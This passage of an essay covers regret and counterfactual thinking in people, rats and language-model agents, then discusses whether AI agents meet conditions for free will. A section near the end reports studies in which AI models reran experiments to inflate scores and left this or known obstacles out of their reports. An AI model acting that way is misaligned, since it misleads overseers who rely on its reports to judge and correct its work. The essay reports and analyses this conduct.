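*The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared 18 healthy people with 5 patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Players repeatedly chose between two wheels of fortune, with the odds displayed, and could win or lose 50 or 200 francs. In some rounds they saw only the result of their own wheel, and in others they saw both results. They then rated their feelings from −50 to 50.

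Healthy players felt bad about losing 50 francs if the other wheel had won 200, but roughly neutral if it had lost 200. The patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the other wheel's result made no difference to their ratings. Healthy players won about 367 francs overall on average, mostly in the rounds where they saw both results, while the patients lost 110. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes felt regret and chose much as the healthy players did.

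Camille and colleagues fitted a model in which players weigh the expected value of each wheel against the worst regret it could cause. Suppose wheel A has an 80% chance of winning 200 and otherwise loses 200, while wheel B has a 20% chance of winning 200 and otherwise wins 50.

- **Expected value:** A is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 200 = 120, and B is worth 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 50 = 80.
- **Worst regret:** a player who picks A may lose 200 while B wins 200, a difference of 400. A player who picks B can miss out on at most 150, by winning 50 while A wins 200.

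The weights that Camille and colleagues estimated imply that, ignoring the model's constant term, a healthy player would pick A about a quarter of the time and a patient would pick it a little more than half the time. Anticipated regret clearly affected the healthy players' choices but had no detectable effect on the patients' choices, which followed expected value.

The task favored players who tried to avoid regret, so this result may not show that regret helps people choose well. To give players enough bad experiences, Camille and colleagues arranged the results so that the wheel with the higher expected value won less often than the other. Patients who trusted the displayed odds therefore lost money. If the wheels had followed those odds, the patients' rule would have earned more in the long run.

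A later study makes the connection between regret and good choices look weaker still. Levens, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *What might have been?*, tested 26 healthy people, 7 patients with damage near the midline of the same part of the brain, and 6 with damage farther to the side. Everyone made 84 choices between gambles for $8 or $32 and saw both results each time. In some pairs, one gamble had both a higher expected value and less risk. Healthy people picked that gamble 77% of the time. The midline patients picked it only 48% of the time, although they felt as much regret as healthy people. The other patients felt less regret but picked it 66% of the time, which was not significantly different from the healthy group.

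Levens and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible. If Camille's patients had damage in both places, the damage at the side could explain their lack of regret and the damage near the midline could explain their choices. Levens's task didn't measure learning, and the team expects patients who feel little regret to do worse on one that did. Both studies are too small to settle much, with five to seven patients in each key group. But Levens's results suggest that people can feel regret and still choose badly, or feel little regret and choose reasonably well.

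Experimenters can also reduce regret in healthy people. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* (2021), participants reported less regret when they received a weak electric current over the orbitofrontal region than when they received a sham treatment. This is further evidence that the region contributes to regret, but it doesn't show that regret improves decisions.

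### Rats that skipped a better offer

In a 2014 experiment, Adam Steiner and David Redish looked for signs of regret in four rats. Each rat had an hour a day to collect food from four "restaurants" around a circular track, each with its own flavor. When the rat arrived at one, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait for the food, from 1 second up to 30 or 45. Each rat had a fairly stable limit on how long it would wait for each flavor, and it usually stayed if the delay was shorter and moved on if it was longer.

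A rat sometimes skipped an offer that it would normally accept and then met one that it would normally refuse. One rat, which would usually wait up to 18 seconds for either cherry or banana, skipped an 8-second wait for cherry and then faced a 25-second wait for banana. Steiner and Redish compared such cases with two kinds of mere bad luck, in which the rat had either accepted a good offer before it met the bad one or rightly skipped a bad offer and then met another.

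After a mistake, rats tended to look back toward the restaurant they had skipped. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, another region involved in evaluating rewards, fired in a pattern typical of arriving at that restaurant. This pattern matched the activity at the moment of choice there much better than the activity when receiving the food. Rats were also more likely to wait for the bad offer, and they spent about 15 seconds on the food instead of the usual 25.

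This is good evidence that rats represent an action they didn't take, even once it is too late to take it. It is weaker evidence that they feel regret, and it isn't evidence either way about whether they believe they were free. It also doesn't show that looking back helped them. Waiting 25 seconds for the banana was a second mistake by the rat's own limits. The rats that waited also tended to have a stronger neural pattern for the missed restaurant, but this relationship fell just short of statistical significance in both brain regions.

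People reacted differently in a virtual version of the task. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* (2021) reports that people who had skipped a good offer were less likely to accept or pause over the poor one that followed than people in the two comparison conditions. In *Mice learn to avoid regret* (2018), 31 mice did a similar task every day for 70 days. At first they often accepted offers with long waits and then gave up partway through. Over several weeks they came to decide more carefully before accepting one, even when this earned them no more food. They may have been learning to avoid regret, or they may simply have disliked abandoning a wait.

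### Children on the second day

Giving someone the same choice twice makes it easier to see whether regret helps them do better next time. O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014) did this in *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, which reports four experiments with 326 children. A child picked one of two boxes and won one token, then saw that the other box contained ten. O'Connor and colleagues counted the child as feeling regret if the child became sadder on seeing the ten tokens, but not on seeing an equal prize in a control game. The next day, the child could pay one token to switch boxes, knowing that the prizes were in the same places. Switching was worthwhile in the first game but wasted a token in the control game.

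Few 5-year-olds felt regret, and only 1 of 26 switched in the first game alone. Nearly all the 9-year-olds felt regret, and most of them switched correctly. Since many abilities improve between those ages, O'Connor and colleagues then tested only 6- and 7-year-olds:

| Experiment | Switched correctly after feeling regret | Switched correctly without feeling regret |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26 of 38 (68%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
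| Second | 38 of 61 (62%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |

Age didn't explain the difference in either experiment, and vocabulary didn't explain it in the second. Children this young generally can't yet anticipate regret, so the benefit seems to have come from the regret they had already felt.

The last experiment suggests how regret helped. Before the second choice, the experimenter asked each child what was in the boxes. Almost all remembered, whether or not they had felt regret, and nearly all switched to the box with ten tokens (35 of the 36 who had felt regret and 21 of the 24 who hadn't). Most could also say how they would have felt with a different prize. So the children who felt no regret could remember and compare the prizes, but they seem not to have used this information until prompted. They still wasted more tokens in the control game, and O'Connor and colleagues couldn't determine why.

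Of all these experiments, this series most directly supports the idea that regret has a function, which is to bring a past comparison to mind when the same choice comes up again. But a question from an adult had much the same effect, and a program could achieve it by searching its records for similar choices. The evidence is also correlational, since O'Connor and colleagues didn't randomly assign children to feel regret. Earlier research had found that children who switch easily between rules are more likely to feel regret, and this flexibility might also help them choose.

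### From "if only" to "next time"

The leading psychological account of why people think this way is the functional theory of counterfactual thinking, which Kai Epstude and Neal Roese set out in 2008. People who fail at something tend to imagine how it could have gone better, which psychologists call an upward counterfactual. *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* (2016) explains two ways this can improve later performance, according to the theory.

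On the content-specific pathway, the person uses the counterfactual thought to identify a better action and forms an intention to take it. A pilot who thinks "if I had understood the controller, I wouldn't have started to land" may resolve to repeat every instruction back in future. Michael Morris and Paul Moore found this sequence of thoughts in professional pilots' reports of near-accidents. On the content-neutral pathway, the thought makes the person try harder or consider more possibilities. A runner who wrongly blames her shoes for a defeat may still train harder. Only the content-specific pathway requires the counterfactual to be roughly correct.

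The theory also implies that people should mostly imagine changing things they could control. A student who fails an exam can study more next time, but can't make the questions easier. Many experiments have found this pattern in adults. A common method is to give people an almost impossible task, such as multiplying 69 by 73 in their heads in 30 seconds, then ask how it could have gone better. In one study by Maloney and Egan, people who mentioned something under their control were more likely to improve on a later task. But in other experiments, adults focused on things under their control only when they were asked to think about the future.

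Jones, Gautam and Redshaw (2025), in *The Role of Controllability and Foreseeability in Children's Counterfactual Emotions*, tested this more carefully with 336 children aged 4 to 9. In the first of their two studies, the child picked a box from one pair and a spinning wheel picked a box from another. The child won four stickers if the balls inside matched and lost four if they didn't. A different pick by either would have changed the outcome, so the two picks differed only in whether the child controlled them. Among the children who lost, the younger ones tended to feel worse about the wheel's box. Many felt worse about their own box only at age 8 or 9. Children who lost were also sadder about whichever box came second.

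In an experiment by Weisberg and Beck, younger children were more likely to feel regret or relief about a card they had chosen than about one selected for them by rolling a die. So children respond to whether they had a choice before they reliably focus on the part of an event they could have changed. If regret evolved to direct attention to controllable mistakes, it appears to do so only after several years of development or experience.

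### When regret teaches the wrong lesson

Regret usually depends on how a choice turned out, which can be a poor guide to whether the choice was good. Someone who picks a gamble with an 80% chance of winning may lose and wish she had picked the other one. If she switches next time, she will probably do worse. *Once bitten, twice shy* (2015) examines this link between regret and switching away from a good option. *Social comparison modulates the neural responses to regret and subsequent risk-taking behavior* (2018) describes another experiment, in which people who regretted being too cautious took more risks in the next round. That makes sense only if one round gives information about the next. Otherwise, it is like the robot with two buttons drawing a lesson from a coin that someone will toss again.

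Counterfactuals can also help people excuse a bad habit. *For Better and For Worse* (2023) finds that frequent gamblers use both upward and downward counterfactuals to justify continuing to gamble. A gambler might think that he would have won if one card had been different, and that he could have lost far more.

According to the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* (2015), imagining a better outcome brings no benefit if the situation can't recur or the person couldn't have changed it. But it can still hurt. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (2021) discusses the finding that silver medalists at the 1992 Summer Olympics were less happy than bronze medalists, apparently because they compared themselves with the winners while the bronze medalists thought of going home with nothing. People who keep returning to a failure in this way, which psychologists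 call rumination, may feel the hurt many times without learning anything new.

Regret can't be necessary for all learning, either. Children learn to walk and talk years before they show any sign of regret, and a program can learn from rewards alone without calculating regret. Regret may still make some kinds of learning faster, as it seems to have done with the boxes.

### Does it help to believe in free will?

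Most psychologists hold that people feel regret only if they feel responsible for the choice. Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021) challenge this in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*. They hypothesize that being forced into an unwanted choice is itself an important source of regret. If they are right, people can feel regret without believing that they were free. Even if they are wrong, people need only a simple notion of responsibility to feel regret. A child who regrets her choice of box has to think that she picked it and could have picked the other one, but she doesn't need an opinion about determinism.

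In *The making of might-have-beens*, Alquist, Ainsworth and colleagues (2015) studied belief in free will. They tried to change the strength of people's belief in two studies and measured its existing strength in two others. Participants then thought about events from their own lives or about imaginary ones. Stronger believers produced more counterfactuals, especially ones in which they had acted differently and things had gone better. According to the functional theory, counterfactuals of this kind are the most useful for learning.

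But Alquist and colleagues counted thoughts of this kind, and having more of them needn't lead to better choices. In the two studies that only measured belief, the influence may also run the other way, since people who often imagine acting differently may come to believe more strongly in free will. The experiments avoid that problem, but researchers usually try to weaken the belief with a short text or video, and the effects tend to be small and inconsistent. Some participants may also give the answers they think the researcher wants. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022), a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, found that such methods weaken the belief, but found no evidence that this has further effects, for example on cheating or punishment.

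The case for an evolved function is therefore stronger for the comparison, which rats seem to make in some form, than for the emotion. Alquist and colleagues favor a cultural origin for the belief in free will. They suggest that societies promote the belief because it helps people to learn and to change in ways their culture values. If so, Pearl could be right that the belief is useful even if evolution didn't produce it.

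## Can language-model agents judge what they should have done?

A language model may write "I should have" after a mistake only because those words often follow a mistake in the text it trained on.

Suppose an agent has to start a web server. It sets the port number to 8080, the server fails, and the agent writes, "I should have read the configuration file first, but I assumed the usual port." We can test this remark in three ways:

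- **Is it correct?** It is if reading the file would have led the agent to the right number. An engineer who saved the agent's state can add that step and rerun the task. She should do so several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.
- **Does it reflect what caused the action?** The agent may have assumed the usual port, or it may have copied 8080 from an example in its instructions. The engineer can change the number in the example and see whether the agent's choice changes too.
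- **Does it improve later behavior?** The engineer can give the remark to some copies of the agent and withhold it from others, then compare them on similar tasks.

A remark can pass one test and fail another. Reading the configuration file is good advice wherever the 8080 came from, but if the number came from the example, the engineer should also correct that example.

### Notes after a failure

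In 2023, Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The model doesn't change, since the note is only added to its prompt. On a standard set of programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Programming suits this method because the agent can run its program and see the errors before it writes the note.

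Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues removed the outside information and asked models to review their own answers to reasoning problems and revise them if necessary. The models didn't reliably improve, and sometimes they replaced right answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also noticed that in some earlier successes, experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing an answer that was already right.

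Those results are about models from 2023. Newer reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, often detect a mistake partway through a problem and go back. In mathematics, everything a model needs to find the mistake is already in the text. But an agent that clicked the wrong link on a website hasn't seen where the other links lead.

One remedy, described in *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), is to let agents check by returning to an earlier state of their environment while keeping a lesson from the attempt they abandoned. Giving existing agents the ability to rewind didn't reliably help, and sometimes made them worse. In the puzzle Minesweeper, agents succeeded 58.8% of the time without rewinding and 63.5% when they could rewind on their own initiative. With up to three attempts guided by reflection, they reached 95.3%, while the best competing method reached 70.8% under the same rules. The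 Minesweeper results may overstate the method's benefit, since an agent that hits a mine and returns to the same board knows where that mine is.

### When the note doesn't help

An agent can have an accurate record of its mistake and still repeat it. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents that run on small language models often repeat a tool call that has just failed. The software around the model adds the failed call and the error message to the transcript, then prompts the model to continue. The transcript now contains evidence against the call, but also the call's exact wording, which the model can copy.

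Suppose an agent asks for a file called "reprot.txt" and learns that no such file exists. If it then writes "I shouldn't have asked for reprot.txt", it is correct, but the misspelled name is now in the transcript twice. If the agent keeps asking for the file because it is copying that name, it works better to stop the model from producing the same string again, which takes no extra resources. A clearer error message or a better model should help if the small model failed to understand the error, which is the usual explanation for such loops.

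Other notes fail because they are too vague. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) includes a Reflexion note by an agent that had failed to pick up a grey key. The agent resolved to avoid unnecessary turns, improve its spatial awareness and act more precisely. Notes like this made no difference to the agent's success in that environment. They are hard to call inaccurate because they don't name any action that would have worked.

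### Rewriting the failed attempt

Hu and colleagues' own method, ECHO, has the model write something more specific. They tested it with GPT-4o in small simulated worlds, each with four objects spread over four rooms. The agent could see only part of the world at a time. It received 16 requests in a row to pick up an object, with up to 64 steps for each, and everything returned to its starting place between requests.

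After each attempt, ECHO prompts the model to identify goals it could have achieved, given what it saw, and to explain how. In one example, an agent failed to get a grey key but passed a grey star along the way. It wrote short directions to the star, which it could use when later asked for the star. Hindsight experience replay would have changed only the goal and kept the agent's actions, whereas ECHO can also remove wasted steps or add new ones.

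ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without such memory, and 42% higher than that of the next best method. Hu and colleagues also checked whether the rewritten attempts were correct by giving the agent 40 of them as instructions. The agent reached the goal in 34 cases. In four of the six failures it strayed from the instructions, and in the other two the instructions contained an impossible step.

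These counterfactuals were therefore mostly correct, and they improved later behavior. However, "I could have picked up the star" is a judgment about what the agent could have done. Its task was to get the key, and directions to the star don't help with that. ECHO also had less of an advantage in a simulated office, where an agent had to find out which colleagues knew the answer to a question. It saved about 1.6 messages per question there, but Reflexion's general notes led to slightly more accurate answers.

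*AgentHER* (2026) stays closer to hindsight experience replay. It keeps the failed run as it is and writes a new request that the run would have satisfied. If an agent was asked to book the cheapest flight and booked a more expensive one that left before noon, the new request might be for a morning flight. The agent's observations must support every factual claim in the new request, and two language models must independently be confident that the run fulfills it. The run then becomes training data, without anyone having to work out why the agent missed the cheapest flight.

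### Training on actions not taken

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train agents to compare their own actions with better ones. The researchers start from records of an expert doing a task. At each step, the model proposes a few actions of its own, and the researchers carry them out. The model then uses the results to explain why the expert's action was better, and trains on these explanations together with the expert's actions.

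In a simulated shop, for example, a customer wants a shirt for at most $20. The expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the model proposes a red one for $30. The model explains that the red shirt is the right color but over budget, while the blue one meets both the style requirement and the budget. This explanation is meant to teach the model to check budgets in general.

The experiment included two useful comparisons. In one, the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives. In the other, it tried the alternatives and learned to predict their results, but never compared them with the expert's. These are the success rates for a model with 8 billion parameters, in the shop and in a simulated household:

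| Training | Shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Explaining the expert's actions without trying others | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Trying other actions and explaining why the expert's were better | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| Trying other actions and predicting their results | 58.6% | 85.9% |

Explanations that the model wrote without seeing the alternatives made it worse, apparently because some contained invented facts, while explanations based on real results made it better. This is strong evidence that someone has to check plausible reasons for an action against what the other actions actually do.

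But in these two environments, learning to predict results helped as much as comparing actions. Comparison had a clear advantage in travel planning, where an itinerary must satisfy many constraints. There, the same model succeeded 17.2% of the time after imitation, 25.0% after learning to predict results and 32.2% after learning from comparisons.

The model also didn't have to work out which action was better, because the prompt stated that the expert's was. The task therefore required a weaker ability than judging what it should have done. The prompt can even be wrong, since some of the model's own proposals also lead to success. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason the comparisons worked best with only two to four alternatives per step.

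### Rereading an attempt with the answer in view

A model can also compare what it wrote with what it would have written had it known more. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), builds this into training. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution. The same model then goes through its attempt again with the feedback in its prompt. At each token, the training program compares the probabilities the model gave to every possible next token with those it gives now:

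L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the problem, f is the feedback, y₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before token t, and π gives the model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Suppose a program skips the last item of a list because the model wrote "<" where it needed "<=". The model had given "<" a probability of 70% and "<=" 30%. After reading the error message, it gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence at that token is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03, so training shifts the model toward "<=". Where the feedback doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero.

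This method comes close to judging, at every token, what the model should have written next given what it had written so far. As *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains, it gives each token its own credit or blame, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score. It also doesn't require the model to say anything about its mistake. But the judgment is only as good as the model's reading of the feedback. If the error message misleads the model, training will teach it the wrong correction.

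Some newer methods again use written reflections or critiques. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) has the model write a reflection on its failure, then read it along with the feedback as it goes back over the attempt. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model receives a written critique, makes a second attempt and then learns to produce such corrected answers the first time. Reflexion's notes last only while they stay in the prompt, but these methods change the model itself.

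### Regret in repeated games

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park and colleagues measured the external regret of language models in repeated decisions and repeated games. The models often kept their regret low, but in some simple cases even GPT-4, then among the most capable models, did not.

In a standard example from learning theory, an agent goes wrong by learning from each round. It repeatedly picks option A or B. In round 1, A loses half a point and B loses nothing. After that, B loses 1 point in every even round and A loses 1 point in every odd round. If the agent always picks the option that would have lost fewer points so far, it picks B in round 2, A in round 3, B in round 4 and so on, and loses a point every time. Over the 100 rounds after the first, it loses 100 points, while sticking with either option would have lost 50. After each of these rounds, the agent would be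 right to judge that it should have picked the other option, but it loses because it keeps acting on that judgment.

Park and colleagues also proposed training models on regret directly. The training program generates many sequences of payoffs, runs the model on them, calculates its regret and adjusts the model to reduce it. Nobody has to tell the model which action was best. Park and colleagues prove that, as the number of sampled sequences grows, their training objective comes to depend only on the model's worst-case regret. As with EXP3, a model could do well by this standard and be unable to name any move it should have made differently. The results on GPT-4 are also too old to show how well current models do.

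### What would have changed the answer?

To test whether a model knows what caused its answer, we can ask it which change to the question would have led it to answer differently, then make that change and ask again. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to revise an arithmetic problem about a care package so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to its revised problem was 22.

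Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) designed a more exact test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one of their three tasks, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are only 1,920 combinations, so the experimenters asked the model about all of them and found the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

When seven models were asked for any change that would reverse their prediction, about 97% of the suggestions worked in the income task, but the changes were usually much larger than necessary. In a similar task with house prices, OpenAI's o3 was asked what would have made it predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it suggested the largest house allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct but gives little information about the smallest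 change that would have raised o3's prediction above $1.5 million.

When the experimenters asked for the smallest change that would work, only about 36% of the suggestions in the income task reversed the prediction. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change about 15% of the time. Random variation in their answers doesn't seem to explain the failures, because when Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed suggestions failed every time. More capable models weren't clearly better at this, nor were models that reasoned at length before answering.

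Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, seem to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences slightly, so that the models' own classifications would change. Larger models succeeded much more often, and each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

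The two results may be compatible. Anyone who knows English can make a review negative by replacing "great" with "terrible", without knowing anything about the model that will read it. But the age at which a model starts to predict a high income is a fact about that model. Larger models may therefore do better with reviews because they know more about language rather than about themselves.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had models name the main evidence for their classification before editing the text. The edits then more closely matched the evidence people had marked as important, but changed the models' answers less often. An explanation can thus become more convincing to people but a worse guide to what the model does. Neither study used a model released after the first half of 2025, so current models may be more accurate.

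### Predicting oneself

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's self-knowledge could be separated from general knowledge. They trained one model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the reply or whether it would favor a short-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's replies from the same records of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own replies better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable. This suggests that the first model did not rely only on what it had learned from the records, since the second had learned from them too.

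In another test, the researchers changed the first model's behavior with further training. Its predictions about itself shifted toward the new behavior, although nobody had trained it to make new predictions. But the models did poorly when the question concerned a longer reply, or when the task was unlike those they had trained on.

A model could do all this by internally computing the response it would give and then reading off the feature. That would let it predict its behavior without identifying the cause. The agent that copied 8080 from its instructions might correctly predict that it would choose 8080 again and still give the wrong reason.

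### Did the model mean to say that?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic describes tests he ran in 2025 of whether models can detect what is happening inside them. He first found the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as bread. He then added that pattern while the model read something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the most favorable settings.

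Another of his experiments comes closer to a judgment about a past action. The experimenter writes part of a model's reply for it, for example inserting "bread" as its answer to what a crooked painting brings to mind, and in the next turn asks whether the model meant to say that. Models usually reply, correctly, that it was an accident, and apologize.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now apologized less often and was more likely to treat the word as one it had intended. Adding the pattern after the word had no such effect.

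The conversation's text is the same in every version, so the model can't be deciding merely from how odd the word looks. An internal representation of bread at the time of answering isn't enough either, because then adding the pattern later should also have worked. The model seems to check whether its earlier internal state made the word likely, which is some evidence that it can use information about the causes of its own output.

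The experiment also shows how this check can fail. The experimenter wrote "bread" in both versions, so the model was wrong whenever it accepted the word as its own. The model can detect roughly whether it would have said the word, and it treats this as evidence that it said it on purpose. In ordinary use the two nearly always go together. But even a correct "I meant to say that" doesn't show what made the word likely.

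### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent may also know about a mistake and not report it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed down training. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

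Both models wrote reports that made their work look better than it was. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's report didn't mention them.

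The models had at least some ability to evaluate their own work. In its remark about fishing, Fable accurately evaluated its action and stated the action's purpose. But it continued anyway, and most of the remark never reached the report. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

Newer models have similar problems. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, scored higher than Sol or Fable by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO", but it didn't write in its report that its method came from existing work.

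In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety document, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An obstacle might be a missing file that kept the model from finishing part of its task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. If instructions about reporting are enough to make the model mention the missing file, it had probably registered the obstacle even when it left it out.

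## Do today's AI agents meet the conditions for free will?

An agent that notices a missing file and leaves it out of its report seems to have had a choice about what to write. Whether it exercised free will depends on what free will requires, and people have proposed very different requirements for machines. List proposes the same three that he uses for humans:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts toward goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
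- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A system has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions. List takes these conditions from ordinary life. Judges treat someone who planned a crime differently from a sleepwalker who hurt somebody, without asking whether the planner could have broken the laws of nature or chosen his own upbringing.

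List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does in order to explain its behavior well. He adapts this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said that we take the "intentional stance" when we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For Dennett, anything we can predict well in this way is an agent by definition, but List treats a successful explanation only as evidence that the system meets the conditions.

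### Which cause made the difference?

Causal control needs the most explaining, because a program's electronic states also cause what it does. On List's account, an intention controls an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without the intention, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With the intention, the agent would also have performed it in other, similar circumstances.

Suppose List raises his arm to vote yes in a committee. He would have kept his arm down if he had not intended to vote yes, and given that intention, he would have raised it even if he had been sitting in a different chair. The exact state of his brain at that moment also helped to produce the movement, but it fails the first test, because his arm would still have gone up if one neuron had fired a millisecond later and put his brain in a slightly different state.

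Willy's weights work the same way. On day 2 the weight for smashing noises was 0.9, and Willy broke the jar. It would still have broken the jar with a weight of 0.89, so the exact number didn't make the difference. Willy broke the jar because smashing noises counted for far more than greetings, which wasn't the case on day 1.

List defines alternatives as possibilities at the level at which we describe an agent, so a deterministic program can have them. Dennett sometimes argued that free will doesn't need alternatives. Martin Luther, told to renounce his criticism of the Church, supposedly answered "Here I stand; I can do no other", yet most people regard his stand as free. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. By that reasoning, Willy could have broken the jar on day 20, when the penalty outweighed everything else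 in its scoring. The man with the aversion to red sugar balls, by contrast, fails the third condition. He would refuse one however much he wanted it, so his desires don't control what he does.

### Voyager and Spitenik

List sets out criteria but doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets them. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that two agents do. One is Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and make them into tools. Voyager uses a language model, GPT-4, to propose a task, write a short program to carry it out and process the game's response. It stores programs that work in a library for later use. The other agent is Spitenik. *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's press release about Martela's study, describes it as a fictional assassin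 drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

The case for calling Voyager an intentional agent is that it sets its own goals. Its designers gave it one broad aim, to discover as many different things as possible, and it chooses its own tasks to pursue that aim. In a desert, for example, it may collect sand and cactus before iron. It then breaks each task into steps and revises them when the game reports an error. Spitenik's goal is to kill someone, and its flight path makes sense only as a means of doing so.

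Voyager usually has alternatives, since there are several tasks it could attempt next. A drone whose target has gone indoors might wait, look for a window or give up. ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, a summary of the study, cites as further evidence the fact that such agents choose differently in similar situations. This is weak evidence, because random word choice alone could produce such differences, as the digits of Willy's generator do. It matters more that Voyager picks its tasks based on what it has and where it is.

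The evidence for control is that each agent's intentions guide its behavior. An engineer could check this with List's two counterfactuals. Suppose Voyager is digging up stone because its current task is to make a stone pickaxe. If the engineer changes the task to catching a fish, the digging should stop. If she restores the task and moves Voyager to another hillside, the digging should start again. She can't run this test on Spitenik, a fictional drone whose author decides how it behaves. Spitenik can therefore illustrate the conditions but can't provide evidence that any machine meets them.

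Martela concludes that both agents have functional free will, meaning that nobody can understand or predict their behavior without assuming that they choose among options and control what they do. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or have what he calls physical free will, which would require their intentions to alter physical chains of cause and effect. ScienceBlog notes that humans can't escape physical determinism either. List would drop the distinction, because he thinks free will is a notion that applies only to agents and that calling it "functional" may wrongly suggest there is a better kind.

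Some philosophers doubt that such systems act on their own. Sven Nyholm has argued that we should see a self-driving car as part of a collaboration in which humans start, supervise and manage what the car does. List answers that a system can have free will while it is choosing, even if it then does nothing until the next prompt, rather like a hibernating animal. Voyager also fits Nyholm's description less well than the car does, since people launch it but don't tell it what to do next.

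### Useful explanations can be false

A critic may say that describing an agent as having goals is useful but false, because in reality there is only an algorithm. Sailors can likewise navigate well by assuming, falsely, that the Sun and stars circle the Earth.

List replies that physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetism because their best explanations depend on them, and that we can believe in an agent's goals for the same reason. He also argues that an accurate low-level description doesn't make a higher-level one false. For example, neurons fire whenever someone votes, but the person still votes for a reason.

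For the first reply to work, an explanation in terms of goals should predict what an agent will do in new situations as well as fit what it has already done. The sailors' model works at sea but would be useless for sending a probe to Mars. A reader commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model able to predict behavior in new situations has to mirror the real causes of that behavior quite closely. For the program that looks up its tic-tac-toe moves in a table, "It wants three in a row" predicts every move until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses.

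By this test, the evidence on language-model agents is mixed. The small models mentioned earlier ask for a file, learn that it doesn't exist and ask for it again. If we explain the first request by saying that the agent wants the file and believes it is there, we should expect the agent to stop after the error message. If we know instead that language models tend to copy strings from their transcripts, we should expect the repeat. The low-level explanation is better at that moment, so by List's standard the agent isn't in control of what it does. It might still have been in control a few steps earlier. List allows for this because he thinks that judgments of free will may come in degrees.

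### Thermostats and corporations

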